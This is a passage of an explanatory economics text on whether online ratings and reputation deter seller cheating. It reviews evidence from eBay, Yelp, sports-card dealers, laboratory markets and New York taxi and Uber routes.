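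Swanson's experiment reduces both problems, because one person ran all the accounts and the researchers counted the lots that failed to sell.

Buyers may also reward a good record with more business instead of higher prices. Tadelis reports that after Eachnet, a Chinese auction site, introduced ratings in 2001, sellers who had completed a larger share of their earlier sales began to sell more products in more regions. Their prices, however, seemed to be lower than other sellers'. Extra sales can deter cheating, just as a higher price can, if the seller profits from each one.

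### Buyers who paid for claims

Buyers weigh a seller's record alongside what the seller says about the goods. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Professional graders score cards out of 10, but many sellers skip the grading and describe the condition themselves. In May 2001 a Ken Griffey Jr. card that graders had scored 10 sold for about $1,450. Ungraded copies whose sellers claimed a 10 sold for $94 on average. Grading cost no more than $20, so a seller who believed the card was a 10 would have had it graded.

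Even so, buyers paid more for cards with higher claimed scores. Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions of five cards for seven months. Other things being equal, ungraded cards with a claimed score of 9 fetched 33 per cent more than those with lower claims, and cards with a claimed 10 fetched 51 per cent more.

Jin and Kato then bought ungraded cards, about half from the sellers with the boldest claims and half from sellers with more modest claims, and sent them to a grading company. Of the 100 purchases in their main analysis, 4 never arrived and 7 were counterfeit. The sellers with the boldest claims committed 9 of these 11 frauds. Their genuine cards scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.37 for the other sellers' cards, so buyers who paid more for bold claims faced a greater risk of fraud and did not get better cards.

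Ratings were a better guide to fraud than sellers' claims were. Sellers with higher ratings were less likely to send a fake card or nothing at all, but their genuine cards were no better than anyone else's. Buyers were more willing to bid on their cards but did not pay more for them. Doubling a seller's rating raised the chance of a sale by about 3 percentage points. Claiming that a card was one grade higher raised the chance of a sale by nearly 5 points and the price by 22 per cent. A seller interested only in the next sale therefore gained more from an unfounded claim than from a good record.

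Sellers with high ratings seldom made bold claims. Jin and Kato suggest that these sellers expected to make many more sales and did not want to risk their ratings, which would be deterrence. The pattern could also come from selection, if honest sellers are the ones who stay long enough to collect ratings.

One fraudulent eBay seller first completed seven sales honestly. He then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of what he had sold. Within a week he ran 27 auctions, 25 of them frauds, and then abandoned the account. The threat of lost business could not deter him, just as no price could keep the parcel seller honest if he could take ten orders before the first complaint.

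Buyers may now give more weight to a seller's record when they judge the seller's claims. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analysed 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers graded the card themselves in 33 per cent of listings, had paid for a professional grade in 4 per cent, and made no claim in the rest.

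Kido and Ohtsubo found that reputation alone made almost no difference to the asking price of a card. But among sellers who graded their own cards, those with better reputations charged more, and buyers were more willing to pay above the market price when the seller had a good reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo combined a seller's number of ratings and percentage of positive ratings into a single score. They estimated that each one-unit rise in this score went with a price about 8 per cent higher for self-graded cards that sold. For professionally graded cards the price was about 7 per cent lower, and they could not readily explain this.

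Jin and Kato found no such link in the auctions they studied. Buyers may have learned since 2001, or the earlier sample may have been too small to show it. The new estimates are correlations, so sellers' skill may explain some of the difference.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain the pattern with a model much like the adviser's condition for telling the truth. Suppose that 30 per cent of ungraded cards are in top condition and the rest are worthless. A card without a claim sells for 30 per cent of a top card's value, so a seller whose false claim is believed gains the other 70 per cent. If a false claim always brings a bad rating that costs the seller $70 in later business, buyers can trust claims about cards worth up to $100. If the rating costs $700, the limit rises to $1,000.

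Reputation is no longer enough for more valuable cards, and above a certain value, sellers with top cards do better by paying for a professional grade. As the model predicts, sellers with better reputations relied on their own word for more expensive cards than other sellers did. But Kido and Ohtsubo chose the size of the penalty for dishonesty themselves, so the model does not measure how much business a dishonest seller loses.

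### Half a star on Yelp

Ratings on the review site Yelp can help separate the effect of a rating from the quality behind it. Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.25 appears as 3.5 stars and 3.24 appears as 3 (The Harvard Crimson, 2011). Restaurants just above and just below this cutoff have almost the same reviews, but their displayed ratings differ by half a star. If those just above it consistently do better, the displayed rating is the likely reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

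Michael Luca of Harvard Business School studied the effect of Yelp ratings in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), using tax-office data on restaurants' revenue. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Luca found that an extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9 per cent, and that the whole effect came from independent restaurants. Diners already know what to expect from a chain, so they learn little from a stranger's review.

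Anderson and Magruder, in *Learning from the Crowd*, used the same method on restaurant reservations. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49 per cent, and the effect was larger where diners had few other sources of information. Such a large reward gives owners a reason to fake reviews. If they had faked just enough to cross a rounding line, the restaurants above it would have differed from those below in more than their stars, but Anderson and Magruder checked and found no sign of this.

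Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022), in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, again compared restaurants on either side of the rounding lines and found that a low rating can also make a restaurant more likely to go out of business.

Luca's figures imply that losing half a star costs an independent restaurant roughly 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of its revenue. If 60 cents of every lost dollar would have been profit, since the restaurant saves on ingredients but still pays the rent and most of the staff, the lost profit is 1.5 to 2.7 per cent of revenue. An owner who expects cheaper ingredients to lower the rating by half a star therefore has a reason to reject savings smaller than this, but the rating alone will not prevent larger ones. Regular customers who notice the difference may do more to deter those.

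### Is the reward large enough to deter cheating?

Using data that followed eBay sellers over time, Maryam Saeedi estimated in *Reputation and adverse selection* that removing the site's reputation system would cut sellers' profit by 66 per cent and buyers' gains from trade by 35 per cent. These figures describe a market in which nobody has a record, so low-quality sellers take business from better ones. A seller who is thinking of cheating considers a much smaller loss, that of losing a good record while everyone else keeps theirs.

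Swanson's 8.1 per cent premium comes closer to measuring this. Suppose a $15 lot costs the dealer $8 to buy and post, so that keeping the money and sending nothing saves $8. If this ruins the record, the dealer can start again under a new name but loses the premium of $1.20 on every later sale. The table shows how likely the dealer must be to lose the record for honesty to be more profitable, if a ruined record never recovers. As before, δ is the weight the dealer gives to the next sale.

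| δ | Value today of the later premiums | Chance of losing the record needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $119 | 7% |
| 0.95 | $23 | 35% |
| 0.9 | $11 | 74% |
| 0.8 | $5 | No chance is high enough |

The reward for a good record therefore looks large enough to keep a busy dealer honest, even if the record reveals only some frauds, but too small to deter someone who sells a few things a year or plans to leave soon. The theory likewise requires a larger profit margin for less patient sellers. But a dealer who cheats in an online market risks only part of that profit, because he can return under a new name and still sell postcards at a slightly lower price.

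The premium may not deter cheating if sellers are unlikely to lose their good record. One bad rating would hardly change a score of 2,000, and in Swanson's second experiment one or two complaints had no measurable effect even on sellers with about a dozen ratings. But Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers' sales began to shrink after the first complaint, which suggests that it does hurt. Resnick and colleagues point out that, to judge whether the premium deters cheating, they would also need to know how much a seller gains from each fraud, how many sales it takes to build a strong record and how many frauds it takes to destroy one, none of which their experiments measured.

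## What did eBay's 2008 rule change show?

Sellers who earn more with a good record have a reason to protect it, but that does not prove that they behave better. In May 2008 eBay made it safer for buyers to complain, and the change applied to every seller at once. If fear of complaints makes sellers careful, they should have become more careful after the change.

Before the change, the buyer and seller in each sale could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and each saw the other's rating as soon as it appeared. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was bad, give the buyer a bad one in return. Under the new rule, sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none.

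Buyers had several reasons to fear a bad rating. Many also sold things on eBay, and listing pages did not separate ratings earned as a buyer from ratings earned as a seller. Sellers could turn away buyers with poor scores, and a buyer with many bad ratings was less likely to win a dispute.

### How often did sellers retaliate?

Hui and colleagues analysed every sale in eBay's electronics category from July 2007 to July 2009. The table shows how often sellers gave the buyer a negative or neutral rating before the rule changed.

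| Who rated first | Buyer's rating of the seller | Sellers who rated the buyer negative or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Positive | 0.04% |
| Buyer | Negative or neutral | 37% |
| Seller | Positive | 0.05% |
| Seller | Negative or neutral | 8% |

The 37 per cent alone does not prove retaliation, because a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides. But sellers who rated first, without knowing what the buyer would say, gave a bad rating in only 8 per cent of the sales that buyers went on to criticise. Some of the gap may arise because sellers rate early when a sale has gone smoothly. But sellers rated first in only 29 per cent of sales before the change, compared with 51 per cent afterwards.

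Some sellers also used retaliation to erase complaints. The two sides could agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller could answer a negative rating with another and then offer to cancel both. Ye, Gao and Viswanathan (2009), in *Revoking and Moral Hazard on eBay*, studied 431 sellers who went on strike in February 2008 to protest against eBay's plans. Of the strikers' visible ratings, 0.22 per cent were negative, compared with 0.35 per cent for ordinary sellers. When the researchers included withdrawn ratings, the figures rose to 0.87 and 0.44 per cent. They read 100 withdrawn ratings and found few cases in which a seller had corrected an honest mistake.

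In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) used laboratory experiments modelled on such sites to study how ratings are distorted, and trade hampered, when buyers and sellers match the ratings they receive. Retaliation lowers q, the chance that skimping shows in the record. At a price of 10 and a δ of 0.9, the parcel seller takes care only if skimping shows at least 44 per cent of the time. Suppose that 60 per cent of cheated buyers would complain if they could do so without retaliation, but a third of those keep quiet out of fear. Skimping then shows only 40 per cent of the time, so the seller skimps, but would take care if there were no retaliation.

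### Did the sellers who stayed behave better?

The open ratings are an awkward measure of sellers' behaviour, because the new rule also changed how freely buyers rated sellers. Klein and colleagues therefore used a second set of ratings. Since May 2007, buyers could also give a seller one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only each seller's average over the past 12 months, and only after at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had given them what. A buyer who feared retaliation could leave a positive open rating and one star in every category. The 2008 rule did not change the star ratings system, so a rise in the stars would suggest that sellers had improved.

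In May 2007 the researchers sampled 3,000 sellers from each of five categories, including laptops, trading cards, and food and wine. They followed nearly 15,000 sellers until July 2009, and about 5,200 of them received enough star ratings to have a published score.

A 12-month average shows a sudden improvement only gradually. If a seller's new ratings rise by 0.06 stars and arrive at an even rate, the published score is only 0.015 higher after three months and takes a year to rise by the full 0.06. The researchers therefore related each score to the share of its ratings that buyers had left since the change.

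The average rating rose by an estimated 0.058 stars, from 4.706 to 4.764, which is equivalent to one buyer in 17 giving an extra star. Most sellers' scores were so close together that this was enough to lift a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median of 4.75 gained 0.090 stars, and those above it gained 0.032.

The departure of bad sellers can't explain these gains, because the researchers compared each seller's scores with that seller's earlier ones. They also checked whether low-rated sellers had been unlucky and were returning to normal. When they grouped sellers by their August 2007 scores instead, the low-rated group still improved only after May 2008.

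The share of sellers becoming inactive each month, about 1.2 per cent when the rule changed, did not rise significantly afterwards either. Low-rated sellers were more likely to leave than the others (33 per cent had gone by May 2009, against 18 per cent), but the new rule did not noticeably speed up their departure.

Klein and colleagues concluded that bad sellers improved rather than left because improving cost them little. To support this, they read 470 negative comments from before the change. Buyers complained of poor communication in 43 per cent of them and slow shipping in 11.5 per cent, and a seller can fix both at little expense. But in 38 per cent the buyer had received nothing. A seller who had been keeping the money without sending the goods would lose a good deal of income by becoming honest.

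Ye and colleagues also credited greater effort by the strikers. Complaints should have risen for all sellers once buyers felt safe to complain. They rose from 0.44 to 0.69 per cent of ratings among ordinary sellers, but only from 0.87 to 0.90 per cent among strikers, which suggests that the strikers had started to treat buyers better. However, strikers who stopped selling had no later ratings to compare, so the figures may partly reflect the worst strikers leaving.

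### Did buyers move to better sellers?

Hui and colleagues also found an improvement. Negative ratings fell by 50 per cent, low star ratings by 19 per cent and disputes by 17 per cent. But they attributed much of this to buyers spending less with bad sellers.

Sellers who had retaliated against buyers lost sales. Before the change, each act of retaliation was associated with 18 fewer sales over the next six months. After the change, it was associated with more than 70 fewer. The average seller made only 30 sales in six months, so a few large sellers must account for much of these estimates.

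To divide the improvement between effort and selection, the researchers asked what would have happened if only one of the two had changed. They illustrate the method with a market of two sellers:

| | Share of sales before | Share of sales after | Sales that go badly before | Sales that go badly after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Seller 2 | 60% | 80% | 5% | 1% |

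Seller 1 is no better than before but has lost half its business, while seller 2 has grown and improved. Across the market, bad sales have fallen by 4.2 percentage points, from 7 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) to 2.8 per cent.

If seller 2 had improved but nobody had changed where they shopped, bad sales would have fallen to 4.6 per cent. That is 2.4 points of the total 4.2-point fall, so effort accounts for 57 per cent of the gain and selection for the other 43 per cent.

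If buyers had moved but seller 2 had not improved, bad sales would have fallen only to 6 per cent. Selection therefore accounts for 1 percentage point, or 24 per cent, of the fall, and effort for the other 76 per cent.

Both answers are valid. Moving a fifth of all sales from seller 1 to seller 2 does more good if seller 2 has already improved, and seller 2's improvement does more good if it reaches more buyers. The method has to assign this joint benefit to either the shift in sales or the improvement, so it gives a range. The first calculation also depends on how sellers who left would have behaved had they stayed, which nobody can observe.

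In eBay's data from the three months before and after the change, selection accounted for 75 to 77 per cent of the fall in low star ratings, 60 to 70 per cent of the fall in complaints and 49 to 60 per cent of the fall in negative and neutral ratings. These figures give the overall range of 49 to 77 per cent.

The range depends on the choice of months and on what the researchers assume would have happened without the new rule. In other versions of the calculation, which compared single months or allowed for existing trends, selection's share ranged from 42 to 97 per cent. That share was generally larger in the first month than over three months. The researchers suggest this is because buyers can switch sellers at once, while sellers need time to improve.

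If so, three months may be too short. Klein and colleagues found a rise of 0.033 stars up to the end of September 2008 and 0.071 after that. A comparison that stops in the summer would miss much of the improvement in behaviour and overstate the role of selection.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies followed different sellers. Hui and colleagues object that every seller in Klein and colleagues' sample had already been on eBay for a year when the rule changed, and that such sellers are less likely to leave than newcomers. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains too many large, professional sellers to represent eBay as a whole, and they could measure behaviour only for sellers with at least ten star ratings a year.

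Both findings could be true, because the threat of lost business works better on busy sellers than on occasional ones. The electronics sales offer some support for this. After the change, the smallest sellers, with fewer than 12 sales a year, received more negative ratings, and their ratings began to recover only after about half a year. Hui and colleagues suggest that bad small sellers had left by then and better ones had arrived.

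The studies also define leaving differently. In the earlier one, people count as having left only when they stop receiving open ratings, including those they receive as buyers, so someone who stopped selling but kept buying would still count as present. In the later one, people have left if they make no sales for a set period. The rate of leaving rose by 1.6 per cent with a three-month period and by 16.5 per cent with a six-month one. With such a large difference, it is hard to say how much faster sellers left.

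Hui and colleagues argue that the number of sellers who leave eBay is the wrong measure, because many people who stop trading professionally still sell an old phone from time to time. A bad seller can therefore lose nearly all their business without leaving.

Klein and colleagues checked whether sellers shrank by counting the star ratings each received, and found no sudden drop. The count covers the past 12 months, so a sudden loss of sales would show up as a slow decline. After the change, the count for low-rated sellers began to fall by about 0.6 ratings a month from a level of 39. But higher-rated sellers stopped growing at the same time, so low-rated sellers declined relative to them no faster than before. This is weak evidence that the rule took business from bad sellers in particular.

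When Hui and colleagues applied their method to the earlier study's data, they still attributed 48 to 58 per cent of the improvement to selection. The same data can support both conclusions because the two methods measure different things. The earlier study tested whether bad sellers left or shrank faster once the rule changed, while Hui and colleagues added up all the business that moved between sellers, including business that would have moved anyway. Low-rated sellers had been leaving eBay at a higher rate all along, and a simple before-and-after comparison counts those ordinary departures as selection. In Hui and colleagues' own electronics data, allowing for existing trends did not reduce selection's share, which was at least 61 per cent. So ordinary turnover may explain their result in the earlier study's data, but is a less likely explanation for the result in their own.

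### What else changed in 2008?

Neither study had a comparison group, because the rule applied to the whole site and no similar market kept the old one. Both therefore rely on little else having changed at the time, but eBay announced the rule as part of a large package. According to ABC News' *EBay Plans Lower Fees, Tighter Seller Standards*, the company also planned to:

- show listings from sellers with unhappy customers less prominently in search results, and those from sellers with happy customers more prominently;
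- cut the fee for listing an item and raise the fee for selling one;
- give its high-volume "PowerSellers" 5 per cent off their selling fees if they scored at least 4.6 stars in every category, and 15 per cent off at 4.8;
- require PowerSellers to have at least 4.5 stars from July;
- delete negative and neutral ratings left by buyers whom it had suspended, or who ignored an inquiry about an unpaid item.

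Several of these changes could have produced the results even without the ban on retaliation. The discounts and the new PowerSeller standard rewarded sellers directly for more stars. The search results moved sales towards high-rated sellers, which would count as selection under Hui and colleagues' method. Deleting ratings could reduce the number of negatives even if no seller behaved better, although it would not explain the fall in disputes.

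Klein and colleagues considered the new order of listings, the discounts, a shift from auctions to fixed prices and the state of the economy, and judged that none was likely to have caused the rise in star ratings. They note that scores were flat before May 2008 and rose immediately afterwards. Hui and colleagues say they cannot rule out the effects of other changes, and their estimates depend on how they treat existing trends. When they compared sellers with their own past instead of with one another, the estimated fall in low star ratings was seven times larger if they ignored those trends, but more than two-thirds smaller if they allowed for them.

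The change is also hard to tie to a single date. eBay announced the package in January, and people began to rate differently soon after. Hui and colleagues' three-month "before" period came after the announcement and included a strike that reportedly cut listings by more than 13 per cent. Sources also disagree on what changed in May. Ye and colleagues say that eBay stopped the mutual withdrawal of ratings then, while Klein and colleagues place this outside the period they studied.

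These doubts matter more for a website deciding whether to ban retaliation than for the wider question of whether records deter bad behaviour. If sellers improved because better scores now brought discounts and a higher place in the search results, they were still improving for the sake of their records.

### Did the ratings still mean the same thing?

Both studies measure sellers' behaviour mainly by what buyers reported, so their conclusions depend on buyers judging sellers by the same standard throughout. In the open ratings, buyers who no longer feared retaliation were likely to complain more, so a fall in complaints, if anything, understates the improvement.

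Ratings from the first weeks show that buyers had been holding back criticism. The share of positive ratings received by people who mostly sold fell by about 0.7 percentage points as soon as the rule took effect, but did not change for people who mostly bought. Klein and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers honestly rating purchases they had made before sellers adjusted. The share then rose again.

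The stars have the opposite problem, because buyers might have become more generous with them after the change. Before it, the stars were the only safe place to complain, but afterwards buyers could also complain openly. Klein and colleagues reply that buyers did not stop using the stars, since the number of star ratings for each open rating rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.46. But buyers could have kept using the stars while giving higher scores. The fall in disputes is better evidence on this point, because a buyer who wants a refund gains little from leaving a bad rating instead.

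Another difficulty is that some buyers leave no rating. The share of electronics buyers who left one fell from 68 to 62 per cent, perhaps because sellers stopped pressing them to. If unhappy buyers were more likely than happy ones to stop rating, sellers would seem to improve when they had not. Hui and colleagues therefore also checked whether buyers came back, which does not depend on ratings. Buyers were somewhat less likely to stay away for six months after a purchase once the rule had changed. However, when they left out the months between the announcement and the change, this result reversed unless they compared each buyer with the same buyer's past behaviour.

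### Is losing customers an alternative to deterrence?

When effort and selection are separated, a bad seller's loss of business counts as selection. But in the theory of repeated sales, the prospect of that loss is what deters sellers from skimping.

In the two-seller market, seller 2 may have improved because buyers were leaving sellers like seller 1. In that case, if buyers had ignored the ratings, seller 1 would have kept its 40 per cent of sales, seller 2 would have had no reason to change, and bad sales would have stayed at 7 per cent. The whole gain of 4.2 points would therefore depend on the threat of losing customers, although the method attributes 24 to 43 per cent of it to selection. But seller 2 might equally have improved for an unrelated reason, such as hiring a better packer, and the sales figures would be the same.

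Effort also affects market share. In the model Hui and colleagues use to justify their method, good sellers who try harder can charge more and so sell more. The researchers acknowledge that this makes selection look stronger. Selling more also gives these sellers a reason to try even harder, because a seller with 200 parcels a month earns twice as much from a given improvement as one with 100.

If the threat of lost business had worked on every seller, nobody would have skimped and lost customers for it, and selection would account for none of the gain. The bad sellers who lost business in 2008 were therefore those the threat had failed to deter, perhaps because improving was too expensive for them or because they did not expect to stay long. A large share for selection shows that these sellers were numerous or large, but it does not show that the threat had little effect on the rest. The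 threat would have deterred nobody, however, if bad sellers couldn't improve and good ones would have taken care anyway.

Members of both teams later studied together how quickly buyers can recognise a bad seller. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) combined a survey of online shoppers with data on sellers who joined eBay in March 2011. They estimate that after 25 sales, which bring about 17 ratings, the record identifies a seller as good or bad with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A bad seller on eBay could therefore expect to lose customers fairly soon. But their model treats each seller's quality as fixed, so it can't show how many sellers would improve to keep their customers.

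## Do people behave worse when less is visible or the end is near?

The studies of eBay's 2008 rule change had to judge sellers' behaviour from ratings, and what those ratings meant may have changed at the same time. A more direct test is whether people behave as the condition for care implies. They should behave better when more of what they do is visible, because that raises q, the chance that skimping shows in the record, and worse when V, the value of their later business, is small.

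Researchers learn most by observing the same people under different conditions. A commitment type behaves the same way regardless of who is watching or how few sales remain. Someone who is careful only when buyers can check, or only until the last sale, is probably responding to the record.

### A market with a known last round

In a laboratory, researchers can decide what buyers see and when trade ends. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, had 144 students at Pennsylvania State University trade with each other for 30 rounds. In each round a buyer could keep 35 cents or send them to a seller for an item worth 50 cents. A seller who received the money could spend 20 cents to ship the item, leaving both with 50 cents, or ship nothing, leaving the seller with 70 cents and the buyer with none. The students took turns buying and selling,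 and knew from the start that the 30th round would be the last.

Each student traded in one of three markets. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice or knew anything about a seller's past. The feedback market paired people in the same way, but buyers saw every shipping decision the seller had made. In the partners market, the same two students traded with each other throughout.

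Buyers paid 37 per cent of the time in the strangers market, 56 per cent in the feedback market and 83 per cent in the partners market. Sellers also shipped more often when buyers could see their records, so completed sales were 2.8 times as common in the feedback market as in the strangers market. Buyers in the feedback market responded to these records, paying 65 per cent of the time if the seller had shipped the last order and 33 per cent if not.

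In both the feedback and partners markets, trade held fairly steady for 28 rounds and collapsed in the last two. The collapse began in round 29 because some of that round's sellers were selling for the last time. In the strangers market, where sellers had no record to protect, trade declined throughout and didn't clearly fall faster in the last two rounds. Nobody could leave the experiment, and many of the students who kept the money at the end had shipped items earlier, so selection can't explain the collapse.

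By backward unravelling, there should be no trade in any round if everyone knows that sellers are selfish. The students behaved more as Kreps and colleagues predicted for players who suspect that a few others are honest. A few students were honest, as some sellers shipped in the last round and sellers in the strangers market shipped 36 per cent of the orders they received. But the same researchers concluded in *Trust among Internet Traders* (2004) that sellers' own morals are not enough to sustain trade without a feedback system.

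The feedback market did worse than the partners market, although in theory it should have done as well because buyers in both could see everything the seller had done. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this happened because buyers in the feedback market did not receive the full benefit of the information they created. Paying a seller with no record returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents the buyer could have kept. If the seller shipped, that information helped later buyers, so the first buyer had little reason to take the risk. In the partners market, the buyer who took the risk also used the information, and paying an untried seller returned 40 cents.

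Sellers in the feedback market also lost sales because other sellers had cheated. Buyers paid a seller who had shipped the last order 67 per cent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58 per cent if it had not.

The experiment shows the effect of an unusually reliable record, because the computer reported every decision accurately. Ratings that buyers leave voluntarily would probably have had a smaller effect.

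### After the first complaint

eBay sellers have no announced last round, so researchers look for moments when a seller's future business shrinks, such as the first negative rating. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, reconstructed the careers of eBay sellers from their ratings. A typical seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage to sales.

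In a draft of the article, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) followed 819 sellers of laptops, collectable coins and Beanie Babies (collectable soft toys), using the number of ratings a seller received as a guide to the number of sales. Laptop sellers received about 93 ratings before their first negative one and only 59 more before their second.

These results fit the idea that sellers try less once they have less to lose. In the model that Cabral and Hortaçsu prefer, good sellers always satisfy the buyer, while bad sellers satisfy the buyer more often if they make an effort. A bad seller with a perfect record makes the effort because buyers may think the seller is good. The first complaint makes buyers almost sure that the seller is bad, so the seller stops trying and complaints arrive faster.

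But the seller may have become less able to provide good service. Cabral and Hortaçsu give the example of a seller who has to move further from a shipping office. Parcels go out late, a buyer complains, more complaints follow and sales fall, even though the seller is trying as hard as before.

Buyers, too, could have caused the faster complaints, if seeing one negative made them readier to leave another. Cabral and Hortaçsu found little sign of this:

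- Sellers retaliated against about a quarter of negative and neutral ratings, but they were no more likely to retaliate against the first than against later ones, so buyers had no special reason to keep quiet about a seller with a perfect record.
- The buyers who left first negatives were not generally more critical than those who left later ones.
- A student compared pairs of comments without knowing which had come first, and judged the second to be the nastier in 51 per cent of pairs.

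Some buyers left a negative rating by mistake, with a comment such as "Good transaction." These mistaken ratings also hurt sales. In 41 cases where a seller's first negative was a mistake, sales growth fell from 14 per cent a week to minus 12 per cent. The rating itself must therefore drive away business, whether or not the seller's service has changed.

Negative ratings left by mistake could also show whether sellers try less after losing a perfect record, because nothing else about the seller has changed. Researchers would have to measure how soon genuine complaints followed. Cabral and Hortaçsu used these ratings only to study sales, so their evidence on effort still comes from sellers whose service may have worsened for other reasons.

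They do offer one argument against this explanation. If sellers' quality changed by chance, some would improve and complaints about them would become rarer, but the data showed no such recovery. The argument is not decisive, since quality may decline more often than it recovers. They conclude that a model in which buyers learn about sellers fits eBay best, but that more data are needed to tell whether sellers' effort also changes.

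### Before a seller leaves

A seller who plans to leave eBay has as little reason to take care as the parcel seller in December. In January 2004, Cabral and Hortaçsu checked which of the 819 sellers were still trading. They found that 152 had made no transactions for 45 days and that the accounts of another 104 no longer existed. Among the sellers who had left and whose ratings were still available, 4.38 per cent of the last 25 ratings were negative or neutral, compared with 1.61 per cent over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings had received 54 bad ones before the last 25 sales and 11 more from those sales.

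We would expect this if sellers cheat once they have decided to leave, but complaints may also cause sellers to leave. A seller who falls ill, for example, might send parcels late, collect bad ratings and stop selling. Cabral and Hortaçsu say that anecdotes suggest deliberate cheating in many cases, but that the data can't separate the two explanations. The laboratory evidence is stronger because the researchers fixed the end of trade in advance, so bad behaviour could not have caused it.

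Sellers also lose less by leaving if a new record is easy to build. Ratings earned as a buyer counted towards a seller's record, and they were easier to get. The share of sellers who had started out mainly as buyers ranged from 22 per cent for laptops to 38 per cent for Beanie Babies. Some were probably collectors who later sold what they had bought. For others, buying may have been a cheap way to build a record before selling.

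### Dealers at sports-card shows

The economist John List tested both predictions with dealers who did not know they were in a study. For *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2005), he sent buyers to collectable card shows to ask for a 1990 Frank Thomas baseball card. Each buyer offered either $20 for a card that would earn 9 out of 10 from PSA, the main grading company, or $65 for one that would earn a 10. Each of 50 dealers received both offers, from different buyers. List then sent every card to PSA for grading.

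The cards bought for $20 scored 7.1 on average, and those bought for $65 scored 8.2. The whole improvement came from local dealers, whose cards scored about 1.5 grades higher at the higher price. Non-local dealers did not supply clearly better cards for the extra $45. A dealer counted as non-local if he rarely attended shows in the area, did not plan to attend more, and had neither a card shop nor an internet business.

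Dealers behaved better when they knew they were in an experiment. In a room next to the show, 30 such dealers received the same offers as those on the show floor. Their cards scored 8.1 at $20 and 9.1 at $65, and local dealers did no better than the others. List estimated that their cards were worth about $20 and $41, compared with $8 and $20 for those sold on the show floor.

Local dealers might have been more honest by nature rather than more worried about their reputations. To find out, List studied used and unused tickets from famous baseball games. Until 2003 no company graded tickets, so a buyer had no easy way to prove that a dealer had overstated a ticket's condition. PSA announced in April 2003 that it would start grading them, and published its criteria in June.

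Before the announcement that tickets would be graded, local dealers gave buyers who paid $30 no better tickets than those who paid $10, and treated buyers much as non-local dealers did. Afterward, local dealers gave better tickets to buyers who paid more, while non-local dealers still did not. The change began before PSA published its grading criteria, so it did not come from dealers learning a new standard. If local dealers had been fair by nature, they would also have given better tickets for $30 before the announcement.

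Dealers' claims about their goods followed the same pattern. The table groups cards with tickets sold after the announcement and compares them with tickets sold before it.

| Dealers | Grading | Sales in which the dealer claimed a quality | Claims that proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Not available | 61% | 18% |
| Non-local | Not available | 58% | 29% |
| Local | Available or announced | 32% | 47% |
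| Non-local | Available or announced | 80% | 9% |

Each figure for claims that proved true is based on 14 to 57 claims, so small differences mean little. But once buyers could check, local dealers made fewer claims, and a larger share of those claims proved true.

List concludes that reputation and quality checks work only together. This is what the condition for care implies, since the expected loss from cheating, δqV, is close to zero if either the chance of being caught (q) or the value of later business (V) is. Before grading, local dealers had later business to lose but almost no chance of being caught. After grading arrived, non-local dealers could be caught but had little later business in the area.

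Even local dealers who had reason to worry about their reputations broke more than half of their promises. Buyers paid an extra $45 for these dealers' better cards, which were worth only about $20 more. The buyers in List's study did not haggle, and a customer who knew the market might have done better.

### Taxis and Uber

Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2018), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, measured how often drivers in New York took passengers the long way round. A taxi passenger who does not know the city can't tell whether a longer route avoids traffic or only adds to the fare.

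The researchers could not see the best route for each trip, so they compared taxi trips with Uber trips that began and ended at the same places and started within 15 minutes of each other. This gave them 95,357 pairs from the first half of 2016. They used short trips in Manhattan as a baseline because drivers there can quickly find another passenger and so have little to gain from a detour.

On airport trips where the taxi meter charged by distance, taxis drove 7.4 per cent further than Uber cars, relative to the baseline. The gap was nearly 2 percentage points wider for passengers from outside the city. Detours also made journeys take longer, and the drivers who knew a route best took them more often. The researchers estimated that detours added half a minute and 0.7 miles to the average metered airport trip, which cost the passenger about $2 with the tip.

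On trips between Manhattan and Kennedy Airport, taxi drivers earned a flat $52 whatever the route, and they drove no further than Uber drivers. Taxi drivers therefore knew how to take a direct route when a detour earned them nothing extra. The result also suggests that Uber drivers, whose fare did depend on distance, were not taking detours on those trips.

Uber drivers did take longer routes when the reward was large enough. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high, which it calls surge pricing. The estimates imply that when a surge doubled the fare, Uber drivers' metered airport trips became 2 to 3 per cent longer relative to taxi trips. The researchers found no such effect on the Kennedy trips, though they had fewer of those to study. Drivers who took longer routes during surges resemble an adviser who is honest with most clients but lies when the commission, G, is large enough.

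Liu and colleagues tested whether dishonest drivers had simply preferred taxis by following 1,892 drivers who moved from taxis to Uber. These drivers took detours in taxis in 2013 but showed little sign of doing so for Uber in 2016. All drivers might have become more honest in those years. The researchers could not check this with people who had stayed in taxis, because the city had removed drivers' identifying numbers from the later data, but 234 people who drove for Uber in both years did not seem to have changed. Uber supplied its data and employed one of the researchers.

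So the same drivers behaved better at Uber, but several things changed at once when they moved there:

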